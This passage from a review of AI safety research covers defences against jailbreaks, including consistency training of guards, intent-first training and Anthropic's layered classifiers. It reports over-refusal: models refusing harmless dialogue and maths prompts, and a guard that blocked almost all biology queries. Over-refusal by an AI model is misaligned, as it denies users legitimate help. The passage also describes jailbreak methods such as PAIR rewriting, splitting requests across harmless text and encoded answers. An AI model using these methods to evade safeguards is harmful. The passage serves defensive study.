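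Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless queries Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers in the model's internal activity than the ones it accepted. This supports the idea that refusal spreads from the training examples to harmless requests that resemble them, although closeness alone doesn't establish the cause.

To fix this, they paired the harmless remainders with helpful answers and used them as the harmless half of the training data. When that half consisted of about 22,000 general instructions, Llama 3 refused 57.2% of ordinary dialogue prompts and 95.8% of grade-school maths problems. With only 248 of the new examples instead, it refused 21.1% of the dialogue prompts and 1.0% of the maths problems.

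The matched examples also weakened the model's defence a little, raising the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 1.4% to 8.0%. When the researchers used the second or third rewordings as harmless examples, the rate fell to about 4%, but the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary dialogue prompts. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals only by searching for stock phrases.

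Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones helped in this study, but the OR-Bench prompts did damage in Karne's. A likely reason is that Xue and colleagues made each harmless example from a harmful one, so the pair differed mainly in the harmful part. The OR-Bench prompts had no harmful counterparts in the same style. No study has yet compared the two kinds of example in otherwise identical training.

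### Rewarding consistency directly

Another approach trains a guard on several paraphrases of one text and penalises it for scoring them differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applied this to guards that check a model's answers. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counted as unsafe.

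The training needs no human labels. For each answer, a language model writes paraphrases and rejects those that seem to change the meaning. The guard scores the rest, and training minimises their average distance from a shared target:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*_i − *p̂*|

Here *n* is the number of paraphrases, *p*_i is the safety score of paraphrase *i*, and *p̂* is the target. Using the average score as the target made guards very consistent but less accurate, because it pushed their scores towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. They used the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few scored much lower, and the 40th otherwise.

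The six guards tested date from 2024 and are no longer current. For the larger Llama Guard 3, training reduced a combined measure of how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict from 44.5% to 24.7%, and raised accuracy on a separate labelled set from 72.5% to 74.5%. The larger ShieldGemma also became more consistent, but its accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%, so about half of its verdicts were still wrong.

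The benefits only partly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. In all six cases, the guards' verdicts became more stable on answers they had confidently scored as unsafe. In three of the six, the guards more often reversed their verdicts on answers they had confidently scored as safe.

Training on a bad paraphrase can also teach the guard to ignore a real difference in meaning. Judged by human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that the paraphrase checker accepted at its basic setting were close enough in meaning. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second would let authorised people in. Training lowered the second sentence's safety score from 0.90 to 0.44, making an ordinary security instruction look unsafe. The method therefore needs the same checks for semantic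 drift as studies of attacks.

Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased answers, not prompts, and didn't test deliberate attacks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies a related idea to the chat model itself. The model answers a plain prompt, and that answer becomes the training target for the same prompt inside a jailbreak. The arithmetic model would learn to answer "I'm checking my daughter's homework. What is 17 times 24?" with the same refusal it gives the bare question. These pairs teach the model to ignore added text, which may not help when an attacker rewrites the question itself.

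A follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), found that training a model to answer a disguised prompt as it would the plain one reduced jailbreak success from 35% to 27% in one test but raised it from 51% to 61% in another. Consistency helps only if the model or guard judges the plain prompt correctly, since a model that answers a harmful request in plain form will learn to answer the disguised version too.

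### Stating the intent before answering

A model can also learn to identify what the user wants before it replies. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) proposed this in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* because safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a reply. An attacker who prevents the usual opening of a refusal can then get an answer. After this training, the arithmetic model would respond to the question about the hall by writing that the user wants the product of 17 and 24, and then refusing.

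To create the training data, the researchers gave another language model 100 disguised requests with their plain versions. For each one, it explained what the disguised request was really asking for, then wrote a safe reply. The researchers added 500 harmless instructions, also with stated intents, so that the trained model wouldn't associate stating the intent with refusal. In use, a special marker after each prompt makes the trained model state the intent first.

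The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests. An attack counts as successful only if an automatic judge gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score. PAIR rewrites the prompt in readable language, and the search attack tries up to 200 versions. The models are from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current.

| Model and attack | No defence | Instructed to analyse intent | Trained on ordinary refusals | Trained to state intent |
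|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 88% | 32% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search | 90% | 17% | 92% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR | 99% | 89% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, search | 99% | 92% | 94% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PAIR | 98% | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, search | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

Intent-first training gave the lowest rate in every row, but it differs from ordinary refusal training by adding both disguised requests and statements of intent. Stating the intent isn't enough by itself, because a version of Llama trained only on the harmless instructions remained easy to jailbreak. There is no comparison with a model trained on the same disguised requests with plain refusals.

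A separate test gives some evidence that the stated intents matter. Yeo and colleagues added the intents to successful PAIR prompts and sent the combined prompts to the original models. Jailbreaks became much rarer for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but the drop was smaller for Qwen.

The method also made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer harmless questions, such as how to "smash" an exam. It lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on grade-school maths and 4.8 on a science test, while Qwen's scores stayed the same or rose. It gave limited protection against attackers who can edit a model's internal activity.

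### Guards in deployed systems

For commercial systems, the most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two guards, one for prompts and one for answers, trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23%.

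The design also had two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, or get the model to give an answer that only made sense alongside the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for the number of seats as a time of day, the answer "4:08" looks innocent to a guard that can't see the question. But such disguises can make the model less accurate. Two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%.

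The researchers used a single guard that reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computing costs, they added a simpler first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the main guard. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

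| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One guard reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are clear, and false alarms could affect at most about one request in 2,000. The evidence that the final version is more secure is weaker, because successful jailbreaks were rare. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and some of the questions and rewards changed.

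These refusal rates are far below the 1% false positive rate in Karne's main tests. When Karne allowed only 0.1% false positives, the guard trained on both kinds of request in three wordings caught 47% of the answered requests, down from 89% at the 1% rate, and the original guard caught none. Anthropic's guards also look only for a few kinds of dangerous content, not for harm in general.

Broader restrictions block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company later rewrote the guard's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the guard. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

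Training models and guards to ignore wording can't settle every cybersecurity case. Anthropic notes that penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, involves many of the same actions as a real attack. Two people can therefore send identical prompts and deserve different verdicts, depending on who they are and what permission they have, so Anthropic blocks such requests until it can limit access to known users.

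Anthropic's safety margin also gives some protection against rewriting, because a dangerous request reworded to look only slightly safer may still be blocked. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a wider margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

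As another layer of defense, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse immediately after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classed as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages cover only conversations the classifier identified, so they would leave out a softly worded request that both it and the model missed.

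### Attackers who adapt

Researchers can use a fixed set of rewrites to compare guards on identical material and find which changes cause failures. Passing such a test shows only that a guard handles rewrites like those in the set. Karne's test had one indirect version of each request, so the 89% result doesn't measure how many requests would get through if an attacker kept rewriting the ones that were blocked.

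An adaptive attacker can also change a feature that the guard wasn't trained to ignore. A guard trained to ignore explicitness may still be fooled by persuasion or by a request divided into pieces. Yeo and colleagues used partly adaptive attacks, because PAIR and the search attack revised their prompts against the defended model. But neither was designed to make the model state a false intent, which is an obvious next step for an attacker who knows how the defence works.

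Tests with people come closer to real conditions. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find universal jailbreaks. In an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found none that made the final system answer all eight questions in the required detail. The team also used a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier jailbreak conversations from testers whose work was not in the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of these. That figure is useful for choosing between designs, but the testers in those conversations were not responding to the new probe.

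The result also depends on who is attacking. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the system with a small guard followed by a larger one. Experts outside the paid programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.
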